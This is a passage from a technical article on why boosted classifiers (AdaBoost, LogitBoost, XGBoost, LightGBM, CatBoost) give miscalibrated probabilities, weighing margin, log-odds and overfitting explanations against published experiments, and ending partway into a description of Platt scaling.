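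Friedman and colleagues' own algorithm, LogitBoost, reaches the same goal with regression trees, which output numbers instead of votes. It begins with F = 0 and p = 0.5 for every case. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute a target for each case, (outcome - p)/(p(1-p)), where the outcome is 1 or 0.
2. Fit a regression tree to the targets, weighting each case by p(1-p).
3. Add half of the tree's output to F.
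4. Recompute p as 1/(1+exp(-2F)).

Suppose the same ten cases, nine of them positive, always share a leaf. In the first round the target is 2 for the positive cases and -2 for the negative one. Their average is 1.6, so F becomes 0.8 and p becomes 0.83. The second round brings p to 0.89 and the third to 0.90, after which the average target is practically zero and p stays there.

Gradient boosting, which modern libraries use, developed from this work. Friedman's original version drops the case weights and fits each tree by ordinary least squares to the gradient of the loss, which for log-loss is the difference between the outcome and p. It then multiplies the tree's output by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to the score. XGBoost and LightGBM also use the second derivative of the loss, as LogitBoost does. Their scores are usually the full log-odds, so the libraries convert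 them to probabilities with 1/(1+exp(-score)).

None of these methods uses a normalised vote. They pass their score through the sigmoid before returning it, and log-loss pushes the result towards the observed frequency. They therefore can't produce the S-shaped curve that comes from reading a log-odds score as a probability.

Log-loss boosting is also evidence against the simplest form of the margin explanation, since it gives easy cases even less relative weight than AdaBoost does. With log-loss, a case with yF = 2 has only 0.036 times the weight of one with yF = 0, compared with 0.135 times in AdaBoost. Yet log-loss boosting gives the correct probability when F reaches its best value, so concentrating on hard cases can't be enough by itself to make a boosted model underconfident.

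A log-loss model can still be miscalibrated for other reasons, such as stopping training too early, which also produces an S-shaped reliability curve. With a learning rate of 0.1, the leaf with nine positive cases out of ten moves only a tenth of the full step each round. Its probability is 0.54 after one round, 0.76 after ten and 0.90 after about fifty, so a model stopped at ten rounds is underconfident. More rounds correct this, whereas more rounds of AdaBoost make the S-shaped curve of f steeper.

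### What current libraries return

AdaBoost in scikit-learn uses neither f nor logistic correction. The documentation for scikit-learn's *AdaBoostClassifier* describes the output as the weighted mean of the base learners' class probabilities, but the code does something else. The source file *weight boosting*, in its June 2026 version, adds up the base learners' votes, divides by their total weight and only then applies a sigmoid. For two classes, this works out as

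p = 1/(1+exp(-2(2f-1)))

Scikit-learn's formula is logistic correction with S fixed at 1, whatever the total alpha is. Its result is always between 0.12 and 0.88, and is a little closer to 0.5 than f is, unless f is itself 0.5. In the example with 21 base learners, where the correct probability is 0.90 and f is 0.68, the formula gives 0.67. Much of the underconfidence users see in this model comes from dividing by the total weight.

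The division is reversible because the library stores the base learners' voting weights. These use the version of alpha without the 1/2, so they sum to 2S. Multiplying half of the `decision_function` output by that sum gives the log-odds, and a sigmoid then gives the logistic correction. The exception is when a base learner makes no training errors. Its alpha would be infinite, so the code gives it a weight of 1 and stops boosting. An unpruned tree often fits the training data perfectly in the first round, and the ensemble is then a single tree whose only probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88.

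With the exponential loss, the gradient boosting classifier in the same library recovers AdaBoost, according to scikit-learn, but it uses a different formula for the probability. *loss.py* converts the score with 1/(1+exp(-2F)), citing Friedman and colleagues. The classifier uses log-loss by default.

| Model and setting | Loss | Output for the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, AdaBoost | exponential | 1/(1+exp(-2(2f-1))), from 0.12 to 0.88 |
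| scikit-learn, gradient boosting, `exponential` | exponential | 1/(1+exp(-2F)) |
| scikit-learn, gradient boosting, default | log-loss | 1/(1+exp(-score)) |
| XGBoost, `binary:logistic` | log-loss | 1/(1+exp(-score)) |
| XGBoost, `binary:logitraw` | log-loss | the score itself, in log-odds |
| LightGBM, `binary` | log-loss | 1/(1+exp(-score)) |

The setting matters in the other libraries too. XGBoost returns a probability with `binary:logistic`, the score before the sigmoid with `binary:logitraw`, and only 0 or 1 with `binary:hinge`. LightGBM's *Parameters* page describes its `binary` objective as log-loss classification, or logistic regression. CatBoost also uses log-loss by default when there are two classes.

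XGBoost and LightGBM both list squared-error regression as the default objective in their general parameters, although their classifier classes use log-loss. A model trained on 0/1 labels with the general default estimates the probability directly, with no sigmoid to keep the estimate between 0 and 1.

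## Third explanation: boosting overfits and drives probabilities to 0 and 1

Logistic correction gives the right probability only if F stops growing at half the log-odds. Buja and colleagues argue that in practice F goes far past that point. When AdaBoost or LogitBoost runs long enough to classify well, its probabilities end up close to 0 and 1, and Buja and colleagues call these estimates "extremely overfitted". The reliability curve is then an inverted S, so this error is the opposite of the one the first two explanations address.

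*Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (Mease and Wyner, 2008) tested the claim on simulated data, where the true probability of every case is known. The journal printed it with responses from other boosting researchers, including the inventors of AdaBoost and the statisticians who derived the half-log-odds result.

### Why the scores keep growing

In the earlier example of ten cases with identical features, nine of them positive, F settles at 1.10 because raising it further would add more loss on the negative case than it would remove on the nine positive ones. Real cases rarely share all their features. If a tree can isolate the negative case, boosting can give the nine positive cases a positive score and the negative case a negative one. Moving these scores further from zero then always lowers the loss, so F can grow without limit.

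A training set is separable if some weighted sum of the base learners classifies every case in it correctly. Freund and Schapire point out in their response that multiplying F by a large enough constant then makes the exponential loss as small as one likes, without changing any classification.

A positive training case with a normalised vote of f = 0.75 and a total alpha of S = 2 has a score of F = 2 × (2 × 0.75 - 1) = 1, and logistic correction gives it a probability of 0.88. If further rounds double S and leave f at 0.75, F becomes 2 and the probability rises to 0.98. The exponential loss for the case falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and log-loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018. Minimising either loss on this case therefore favours the change, even though new cases like it are no more likely to be positive.

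Kristin Bennett tracked the loss in reruns of Mease and Wyner's simulations. It fell towards zero with stumps, eight-leaf trees and sixteen-leaf trees, and fastest with the largest trees. With sixteen-leaf trees, it dropped below 10⁻³²² after 1,017 rounds. The computer couldn't handle a number that small, and the program stopped with a division by zero. By then yF was above 700 for every training case, while a probability of 0.99 requires a score of only 2.3. Bennett cites Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) for the result that AdaBoost approximately maximises the margin. A margin can't exceed 1, so the scores get this large because S grows.

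The same ensemble can be underconfident or overconfident, depending on the formula used to turn its votes into probabilities. Suppose each of ten base learners has a weighted error of 0.2, so that each alpha is 0.69 and S is 6.9. Suppose also that a case with a true probability of 0.9 receives two thirds of the weighted vote. Its f is 0.67, which is too low, but its F is 2.3, and logistic correction turns that into 0.99, which is too high. An S-shaped curve for f is therefore no evidence against overfitting in F.

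### Mease and Wyner's simulations

In the main simulation, each case has twenty features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only five of them affect the outcome. If those five add up to more than 2.5, the case has a 90% chance of being positive, and otherwise a 10% chance. A perfect model would give every case a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 and misclassify 10% of cases. Mease and Wyner trained AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees on 200 cases and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

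After only ten rounds, logistic correction gave almost all the new cases probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99. Yet classification error was lowest after the full 1,000 rounds, averaging 24.6% over 100 repetitions.

When nearly every prediction is close to 0 or 1, each misclassified case adds about 1 to the total squared error and the other cases add almost nothing. The Brier score is then about equal to the error rate, here 0.25. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case has the same Brier score, even though AdaBoost classifies three quarters of the cases correctly. Moving the extreme predictions to 0.25 and 0.75 would lower the Brier score to about 0.19, so calibration error accounts for at least 0.06 of the original score.

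The probabilities sometimes take longer to become extreme. In a second simulation, with 400 training cases, the true probability alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 across ten bands of a single feature. After ten rounds the predictions were still spread out, but after 1,000 rounds almost all were again below 0.01 or above 0.99.

In the main simulation, the exponential loss on new cases rose from the start, so a rule that stopped training when this loss began to rise would have stopped after one round. Buja and colleagues report the same conflict between loss and classification error in several examples, where log-loss on new cases was lowest after the first round but classification error was lowest after the last, which was at least the 800th.

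### Why classification error misses the problem

A classification depends only on the sign of F, so a probability estimate can be inaccurate and still give the correct classification. Freund and Schapire illustrate that when the true probability is 0.2, an estimate can be wrong by almost 0.3 and still fall on the correct side of 0.5, whereas at 0.49 an error of just over 0.01 can change the classification.

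The table shows what happens to a group of new cases with a true probability of 0.9 as their shared score F grows.

| Boosting score F | Probability after logistic correction | Cases misclassified | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 10% | 0.119 | 0.413 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 10% | 0.097 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.800 |

Classification error is the same in every row. Log-loss more than doubles between F = 1.10 and F = 4, where it exceeds the 0.693 that comes from predicting 0.5. The Brier score hardly changes, and RMSE rises only from 0.300 to 0.316, so overconfidence about cases on the correct side of 0.5 is easy to miss if one measures only RMSE. Overconfidence raised RMSE much more in the simulation because many of the confident predictions were on the wrong side.

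Buja and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Wyner doubled every alpha, to ln((1-e)/e). Each round then multiplies the average exponential loss on the training data by e + (1-e) = 1, so the loss never falls. With C4.5 trees, the error on new cases after more than 200 rounds was still similar on average to that of ordinary AdaBoost. Accurate classification is therefore weak evidence that F is the right size.

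### Getting probabilities from classifications

If the sign of F is reliable but its size isn't, one solution is to use only the sign. Mease, Wyner and Buja proposed such a method in 2007, and Buja and Stuetzle summarise it in their response to Mease and Wyner. The method trains several classifiers, each with different costs for the two kinds of error, then combines their classifications into a probability. Oversampling or undersampling one class has the same effect as changing the costs.

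For example, AdaBoost can find the cases with a probability above 0.8 if it is trained on a set with four copies of every negative case. Among cases with the same features, the positives then outnumber the negatives only if p > 4(1-p), which means p > 0.8. Discarding three quarters of the positive cases instead gives the same threshold. Other ratios give other thresholds, and a case classified as positive at 0.7 but negative at 0.8 has an estimated probability between the two.

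Buja and colleagues say that these estimates perform quite well. The method requires no change to AdaBoost and no early stopping, but using nine thresholds means training nine ensembles. Buja and Stuetzle warn that the boundaries between the regions are jagged and "pockmarked with holes", which makes the estimates hard to interpret.

### Stopping by log-loss

Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Rejoinder*, replied to Buja and colleagues. They agree that AdaBoost and LogitBoost overfit probabilities when one chooses the number of rounds to get the best classification, but call this "the wrong strategy". Their alternative is to choose the number of rounds by log-loss:

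1. Set aside part of the training data and boost on the rest.
2. After each round, compute log-loss on the part set aside.
3. Repeat with other parts set aside and average the results, which is cross-validation.
4. Use the number of rounds with the lowest average.

In the table above, this rule would stop near F = 1.10, whereas classification error does not favor any of the four rows. Bühlmann and Hothorn say the resulting probabilities are often reasonable and sometimes very accurate, depending on the base learners, the problem and the amount of noise.

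Bühlmann and Hothorn also ran their own simulation. It again has twenty features, five of which matter, but the log-odds are 8 times the sum of (x - 0.5) over those five. If all five are at 0.55, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88. If all five are at 0.6, the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.98. They trained log-loss boosting with a learning rate of 0.1 on 100 cases and tested it on 2,000, repeating this 50 times.

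Bühlmann and Hothorn found that stumps did significantly better than trees with about six to eight leaves, the reverse of Mease and Wyner's result. Early stopping was important for the probabilities, especially when they were judged by log-loss. When judged by average distance from the true probability, the stumps had not overfitted even after 1,000 rounds. This surprised Bühlmann and Hothorn a little, and they attributed it to the low level of noise in the simulation.

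They attribute the reversal to the shape of the log-odds. In Mease and Wyner's simulation, the log-odds jump from -2.2 to 2.2 when the sum of the five features reaches 2.5, and no sum of single-feature functions can produce that jump. Stumps can therefore find a good boundary between the classes, but they can't fit the probabilities on either side. In the new simulation, the log-odds are a sum of single-feature functions, which suits stumps. But Mease and Wyner also tried a smooth model with log-odds of this kind and reported results very similar to their originals. They didn't publish the figures, so it is hard to tell why the two sides disagree.

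### What early stopping costs

Buja and colleagues accept that early stopping by log-loss might produce reasonable probabilities, but say that the resulting classifiers would be "entirely uncompetitive". Bühlmann and Hothorn agree that classification needs more rounds than probability estimation, but put the benefit of the extra rounds in Mease and Wyner's examples at only 1–2%. Their remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy is lost by stopping early to get better probabilities.

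Buja and Stuetzle explain the conflict by noting that a proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of classification losses for every possible ratio of misclassification costs. A model must therefore classify fairly well at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to get a good log-loss, but only at 0.5 to get good accuracy. Because boosting adds trees in order, someone who needs both can train once and use, say, the first hundred trees for probabilities and all thousand for classification.

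The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Friedman and colleagues repeated Mease and Wyner's main simulation 20 times and found that a learning rate of 0.1 made both stumps and eight-leaf trees classify better, and that stumps with this rate did best. Mease and Wyner had found that the same rate made eight-leaf trees worse by 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. The two groups used different boosting software, which may explain the conflict.

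Friedman and colleagues also examined the probabilities from the stumps with the low learning rate after 250 rounds, when they were closest on average to the true values. These probabilities were too close to 0.5, so stopping at the best round had left the model underconfident. On the same problem, AdaBoost with larger trees was severely overconfident after ten rounds. An early-stopped model may still need a calibrator, which may have to move its probabilities away from 0.5.

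Stopping by classification error can sometimes protect the probabilities as well. Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov ran AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees on 500 cases with two features, and its classification error began to rise after tens of rounds. The probabilities deteriorated much faster, but they were still fairly good when classification error was lowest. After 200 rounds, most of the error in the probabilities came from cases that were easy to classify, where Bickel and Ritov thought it didn't really matter. It doesn't matter if one only needs to classify at a threshold of 0.5, but it does for a decision with a threshold of 0.8, or for a lender who sets interest rates by the probability of default.

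### A theorem about calibration and boosted trees

Early stopping by log-loss is a practical method, but the 2007 exchange contained no guarantee that it produces calibrated probabilities. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error and its relationship with functional gradient*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) derived bounds on the calibration error of gradient boosted trees.

They measure it with the smooth calibration error, which requires no bins. For each case, p is the prediction and y is the outcome, now coded as 1 or 0. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of c(p)(y - p) over all functions c that stay between -1 and 1 and never change by more than p does.

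In the earlier example of twenty cases, the average of y - p is 0.2 for the ten cases predicted at 0.7 and -0.2 for the ten predicted at 0.3. Since the predictions are 0.4 apart, c can differ by at most 0.4 between the groups, and the smooth calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. This is much smaller than the ECE of 0.2, but it doesn't drop to zero when the two groups share a bin.

This measure suits gradient boosting because, under log-loss, each new tree is also fitted to y - p. If some smooth function of the current score still predicts y - p, a deep enough tree can represent that function, and adding the tree lowers the loss. The loss can't fall forever, so eventually no such function should predict much of y - p.

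Futami and Nitanda prove that, for the best of the first T rounds, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most a constant times B²/(T+2), where B limits each tree's output. This bound alone is weak evidence of calibration on new cases, because a model that has separated its training set and predicts exactly 0 and 1 is perfectly calibrated on that set. A second bound covers new cases by adding terms that shrink as the training set grows. For trees of a fixed depth, reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε and, ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of training cases proportional to 1/ε².

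The theorem applies to a special form of boosting in which each new score is a weighted average of the old score and the new tree, whereas ordinary gradient boosting adds the tree to the score. The new tree's weight is one half in the first round, one third in the second, and so on. The score can therefore never exceed B, which rules out the unlimited growth that Buja and colleagues warned about.

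That limit also means that the theorem needs some further condition, because it can't be true for every training set as stated. With B = 2, which the theorem allows, all probabilities lie between 0.12 and 0.88. If 95% of the training cases are positive, the average prediction is too low by at least 0.07, so the smooth calibration error is at least 0.07 after any number of rounds, yet the stated bound shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the trees already in the score hold at most half of the total weight, but with these step sizes they hold 90% of it after nine rounds.

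The theorem also requires trees at least as deep as the number of features. With 30 features, a tree of depth 30 can have about a billion leaves. The bound for new cases contains the square root of the ratio of leaves to training cases, so with that many leaves it is uninformative until there are more than a billion training cases, unless its unspecified constant factor is tiny. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the depth requirement is stricter than practice suggests is necessary, since shallow trees are often well calibrated.

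Their experiments support this. On a simulated problem with two features and on a breast cancer dataset with 30, the smooth calibration error on the training data fell as the number of rounds increased, even when the trees were shallower than the theorem requires. On new cases the error didn't necessarily fall, and it showed overfitting in much the same way as log-loss. When they enlarged the simulated training set and raised the number of rounds in proportion to the square root of its size, the error on new cases fell too.

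XGBoost and similar libraries usually add up shallow trees with no fixed limit on the total score, and Futami and Nitanda's bounds don't cover that procedure. Even where the bounds apply, they concern the best round rather than the last and give no way to tell which round is best, so one still has to choose the number of rounds on held-out data.

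## Which explanation holds for stumps, full trees and current boosting libraries

The three explanations imply different things about which corrections should work. If F is half the log-odds, logistic correction should be enough. If boosting overfits, logistic correction should fail, but a calibrator fitted on new cases should still work. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana ran the experiment that comes closest to distinguishing them. They applied the same five treatments to boosted stumps, which usually can't separate a training set, and to boosted full trees, which often can.

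### Five treatments for stumps and full trees

In "Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting", Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana boosted five kinds of stump for up to 8,192 rounds and ten kinds of full tree for up to 2,048 on each of eight problems. They checked the ensembles after 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and reported the log-loss of the best ones on large test sets. Two of the treatments, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fit a calibrator to cases that the ensemble hasn't trained on. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

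The table gives the mean log-loss over the eight problems and the log-loss on LETTER.P2, where the task is to distinguish the letters A to M from the rest.

| Treatment | Stumps, mean | Full trees, mean | Stumps, LETTER.P2 | Full trees, LETTER.P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised vote f, uncorrected | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.802 | 0.390 |
| Logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 | 0.545 | 0.526 |
| Log-loss boosting | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.579 | 0.346 |
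| Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 | 0.544 | 0.145 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 | 0.549 | 0.141 |

These figures evidently use base-2 logarithms, so predicting 0.5 for every case gives a log loss of 1. With natural logarithms it would give 0.693, and every result on SLAC, where half the cases are positive, would be worse than that.

Each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts a different pattern:

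| Treatment | Margins | Log-odds | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised vote f | underconfident | underconfident once the total alpha is large | no clear prediction |
| Logistic correction | still underconfident | accurate | accurate for stumps, overconfident for full trees |
| Log-loss boosting | still underconfident | accurate | accurate for stumps, overconfident for full trees |
| Fitted calibrator | accurate | accurate | accurate |

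For stumps, the log-odds explanation holds very well. On LETTER.P2, f has a log-loss of 0.802, not much better than predicting 0.5 every time. Logistic correction lowers this to 0.545 without fitting anything, and Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, gets 0.544. F must therefore have been close to half the log-odds. If boosting had left the model underconfident on easy cases, F would have been too small, and Platt scaling would have lowered the log-loss further by scaling F up. Logistic correction's log-loss was within 3% of Platt scaling's on seven of the eight problems and 14% higher on the soybean problem, HS.

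The uncorrected votes of stumps (f) can be worse as probabilities than predicting the base rate for every case. On LETTER.P1, where 3% of cases are positive, f has a log-loss of 0.28, while predicting 3% for every case would give about 0.19.

The log-odds explanation fails for full trees. On LETTER.P2, logistic correction raised the log-loss from 0.390 to 0.526, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.145. Both methods pass f through a sigmoid, but logistic correction sets the steepness from the total alpha, which makes the sigmoid far too steep for full trees. Logistic correction did worse than the uncorrected votes on seven of the eight problems, although one of the seven was nearly a tie. On MEDIS, where 11% of cases are positive, its log-loss of 0.56 was worse than the 0.50 from predicting 11% for every case.

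Log-loss boosting does no better with full trees. Its mean of 0.499 is slightly worse than that of the uncorrected votes, and it beat them on only four problems. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who found this surprising, attribute the failure to how quickly full trees separate the training set. It occurred even though boosting could stop after as few as two rounds. The overfitting explanation predicts both failures, and the log-loss failure shows that AdaBoost's exponential loss isn't the cause.

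The change comes early as trees get deeper. The two researchers also boosted trees with two levels of splits, and logistic correction was already less effective on these than Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The two-level trees did better than stumps but worse than full trees.

Full trees still produce more informative scores than stumps. After Platt scaling, mean log-loss is 0.380 for full trees and 0.464 for stumps, and on LETTER.P2 the log-loss for full trees is about a quarter of that for stumps. The flexibility that makes F too large also helps the ensemble distinguish between new cases.

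One weakness of the experiment is that each figure describes the best model for its treatment, so the corrected and uncorrected figures in a column may come from different kinds of tree or different numbers of rounds. The failure of logistic correction on full trees is more striking because its figure describes the best model across ten kinds of tree and eleven stopping points.

### How one ensemble can err in both directions

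Most of the disagreement goes away if one allows F to be too large by some factor k. Suppose that F is k times half the log-odds, so that k = 1 means F is exactly right. The true probability is then

p = 1/(1+exp(-2F/k))

Logistic correction leaves out k, so it is overconfident whenever k is greater than 1. For the normalised vote f, F = S(2f-1), where S is the sum of the alphas, so the reliability curve of f has a slope of S/k at f = 0.5. Whenever k is less than S, the curve is S-shaped and f is underconfident.

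Both errors therefore occur together for any k between 1 and S. In the earlier example of ten base learners with an error of 0.2 each, S was 6.9 and k was about 2.1, so f was too low and logistic correction gave too high a probability. Since S grows with every round, k can easily be greater than 1 and still far below S.

The 2005 results imply that k is close to 1 for stumps. For full trees, k is well above 1 but still below S, because f gave an S-shaped curve on all eight problems. The two sides often examined different numbers. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana drew reliability diagrams from f and found underconfidence, whereas Mease and Wyner applied logistic correction to F and found predictions near 0 and 1.

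Using a single k is a simplification, but the data give it some support. If F were inflated by very different amounts at different scores, isotonic regression should clearly beat a sigmoid, because it can fit any increasing curve. For full trees the two are almost equal, at 0.381 and 0.380.

The margin explanation still holds in a weaker form, since the margins of easy cases do shrink when S outgrows F. Breiman's stronger idea, that boosting makes easy and doubtful cases look alike, fits the results less well. If that happened on new cases, no calibrator could separate them. Yet after calibration, boosted full trees had the lowest log-loss of the ten learning methods that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared.

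### Calibration slope

Current gradient boosting libraries don't return f, so for them only the size of the log-odds is in doubt. Calibration slope measures this directly. De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, describes the method, which is to fit a logistic regression on new cases:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If a model's log-odds are k times too large, its slope is 1/k.

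For example, suppose a model predicts 0.9 for half of its cases, of which 85% are positive, and 0.1 for the other half, of which 15% are positive. The predicted log-odds are 2.20 and -2.20, and the observed ones are 1.73 and -1.73. The slope is 1.73/2.20 = 0.79, so the model is overconfident.

The slope describes only the average tendency. Berta and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 0.6 when the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 0.99. The model is overconfident near 0.5 and underconfident near 1, and a single slope cannot represent both errors.

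### Spiegelhalter's Z

The largest recent comparison of the three main libraries uses a different measure, Spiegelhalter's Z. It tests whether a model's Brier score is what one would expect if its probabilities were right. Z adds up the differences between the actual and expected squared errors and divides by the standard deviation that the total would have under perfect calibration:

Z = Σ(y - p)(1 - 2p) / √( Σ(1 - 2p)² p(1 - p) )

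where y is 1 or 0. For a calibrated model, Z is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its absolute value exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time and averages 0.80.

*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) reports the absolute value of Z for 30 binary classification tasks with five train-test splits each, or 150 dataset-fold pairs.

| Library | Share of pairs above 1.96 | Median absolute Z | Mean absolute Z |
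|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 9.57 | 8.70 |
| LightGBM | 80.7% | 5.15 | 5.61 |
| CatBoost | 40.0% | 1.57 | 1.88 |

All three libraries are miscalibrated more often than chance would allow, including CatBoost, which Manokhin classes as well calibrated. But the numbers don't show how large the errors are, because Z grows with the square root of the number of test cases. The model above that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected Z of 1.7 with 100 test cases, 5.3 with 1,000 and 16.7 with 10,000, although its calibration slope is 0.79 throughout. The datasets have roughly 500 to 50,000 cases, so their test folds have about 100 to 10,000, and a mean of 8.70 could come from modest errors on large datasets. The ranking of the libraries is more informative, since all three were tested on the same cases.

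The table also doesn't give the direction of the errors. It reports only the absolute value of Z, but the sign would help, since a positive Z means that the squared errors are larger than the predictions imply, as happens with overconfidence.

Z can also miss errors. Manokhin warns that it mainly tests whether the average prediction matches the overall frequency, and so may miss a wrong slope. When predictions are spread evenly around 0.5, the formula implies nearly the reverse, and Z can miss an error in the average. Suppose equal numbers of cases are predicted at 0.9 and 0.1, and 85% of the first group and 5% of the second are positive. Every prediction is too high by 0.05, but the factor (1 - 2p) is negative at 0.9 and positive at 0.1, so the two errors cancel and the expected Z is zero. The warning makes more sense for a rare outcome, where nearly all predictions are on the same side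 of 0.5.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), the source of the data, tested 21 classifiers without tuning. The comparison therefore partly reflects default settings, such as the number of rounds and the size of the trees. The Explainable Boosting Machine had the best average rank on absolute Z of the boosted models, at 6.4. It adds up functions of single features and some pairs of features, which makes it a modern relative of boosted stumps. CatBoost had an average rank of 7.9, LightGBM 13.2 and XGBoost 16.7. This fits the 2005 finding that simpler base learners give better log-odds, but the models differ in many other ways.

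Indirect evidence suggests that the calibration errors of XGBoost and LightGBM are mostly overconfidence. Correcting underconfidence tends to lower the Brier score and log-loss by similar proportions. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, the Brier score fell by 31% and log-loss by 26%. Correcting severe overconfidence lowers log-loss much more than the Brier score, because log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Manokhin found that one calibrator cut XGBoost's log-loss by more than 10% on average but its Brier score by only 5%. For LightGBM, the reductions were more than 6% and 1.5%. Reliability curves or slopes for the same models would show directly whether they are mostly overconfident.

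### The direction of error in gradient boosting

Studies that report the direction of miscalibration disagree about it. The clearest case of underconfidence is in *Contrast Trees and Distribution Boosting* (2019). Friedman, who invented gradient boosting, trained a log-loss model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. He then used a contrast tree to search for groups of cases where the observed frequency differed most from the mean prediction. In one group with 40% of the test cases, 3.7% of people had high incomes, but the mean prediction was 18%. In another group, the frequency was 84% and the mean prediction was 73%.

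Friedman attributed the miscalibration to log-loss, arguing that the logistic transform suppresses the influence of extreme probabilities. Switching to squared error reduced the average gap between observed frequency and predicted probability to a third or less of its former value. Classification error fell only from 13.0% to 12.9%, so the miscalibration could not be detected from accuracy.

His explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that log-loss is lowest at the true probability. In log-odds, the observed frequencies in the two groups are about 2.1 and 1.7 times as far from zero as the mean predictions, so the predicted log-odds were roughly half as large as they should have been. Stopping too early with a low learning rate could cause this, and so could leaving the factor of 2 out of the formula that turns F into a probability. Friedman's comparison doesn't rule out either. His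 test is also stricter than a reliability diagram because it groups people by their features, and a model can be calibrated overall but still be wrong about particular groups.

A better reason to expect mild underconfidence from current libraries is that their learning rate slows the growth of the score. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a method for calibrating predictions within many subgroups at once, notes that one can improve a model regularised this way by multiplying its log-odds by a factor slightly above 1. The method, which uses LightGBM, therefore rescales the log-odds after every stage. Such a factor corresponds to a calibration slope slightly above 1, but this argument rests on the method's design rather than on measured slopes.

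Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023), in *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, found slight overconfidence instead. They trained XGBoost to predict machine failures in a dataset of 10,000 cases, of which 339 were failures. The expected calibration error over all cases was only 0.006, largely because most cases were obviously not failures and had small errors. Among the cases that XGBoost predicted to be failures, the error was 0.036 and the model was slightly overconfident. A random forest was very underconfident in its own failure predictions, with an error of 0.147.

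*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.022 to 0.024 for uncorrected XGBoost, lower than after recalibration. This suggests that there was little to correct. Expected calibration error has no sign, so the result doesn't show the direction of the remaining errors.

Sudjianto and Burakov (October 2026) report the most direct measurements in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They trained XGBoost with trees of depth 4, a learning rate of 0.05 and early stopping on five simulated datasets, each with 100,000 training records, and on ten random splits of a real dataset of 9,443 home-equity credit records.

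| Data | Calibration slope before any recalibration | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit records, five datasets | 1.00 to 1.02 | almost exactly right |
| Real credit records, ten splits | 0.91 to 1.08 | sometimes overconfident, sometimes underconfident |

On the real data, each model had fewer than 4,000 training records and about 1,400 test records. Sudjianto and Burakov attribute the spread in calibration to these small samples rather than to a consistent error. With the same settings and far more data, the slope was almost exactly 1. A gradient boosting model can therefore give well-calibrated log-odds without correction, even when its trees are more than two levels deep. In 2005, logistic correction was already less effective with two-level trees.

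The 2005 version of log-loss boosting, by contrast, used full trees and had no learning rate, so the scores could grow very quickly. Shallow trees, small steps and early stopping all slow that growth. Slowing it too much makes the model underconfident, and slowing it too little leaves the model overconfident. The right amount depends on the size of the training set. Futami and Nitanda saw overfitting with only 200 training cases.

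Knowing which library trained a model therefore gives little indication of whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. XGBoost was slightly overconfident about machine failures, nearly perfectly calibrated on simulated credit records and inconsistent on real ones. This variation may also help explain why Berta and colleagues found no calibrator that consistently improved on the uncorrected predictions of tuned classical models. Finding out which way a particular model errs requires measuring its calibration slope or plotting its reliability curve on new cases.

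## How the calibration fixes work

Every calibrator fits a curve from a model's output, s, to a probability, using a calibration set of labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on. The methods differ mainly in which curves they allow. A more flexible method can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more cases to avoid fitting the noise in the calibration set.

Two examples illustrate this, each with 500 calibration cases, 100 at each of five outputs. In the first, s is the normalised vote of a boosted ensemble with a total alpha of 2, and the score F is half the log-odds, so the reliability curve is S-shaped. In the second, s is an overconfident probability whose log-odds are twice the correct value, so the curve is an inverted S. Both curves are symmetric around 0.5, so the table gives only the upper half.

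| Example | Model output s | Observed frequency | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 0.7 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| S-shaped | 0.9 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Inverted S | 0.9 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inverted S | 0.99 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) devised his method for support vector machines, whose raw outputs aren't probabilities. It passes the output through a sigmoid with two parameters:

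p = 1/(1+exp(As+B))

A is negative, so p rises with s. The curve crosses 0.5 at s = -B/A, where its slope is -A/4. Maximum likelihood picks the A and B with the lowest log-loss on the calibration set. Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that this problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a worse local minimum. At the solution, the average of p equals the average of the targets, and the remaining errors have no linear trend in s.

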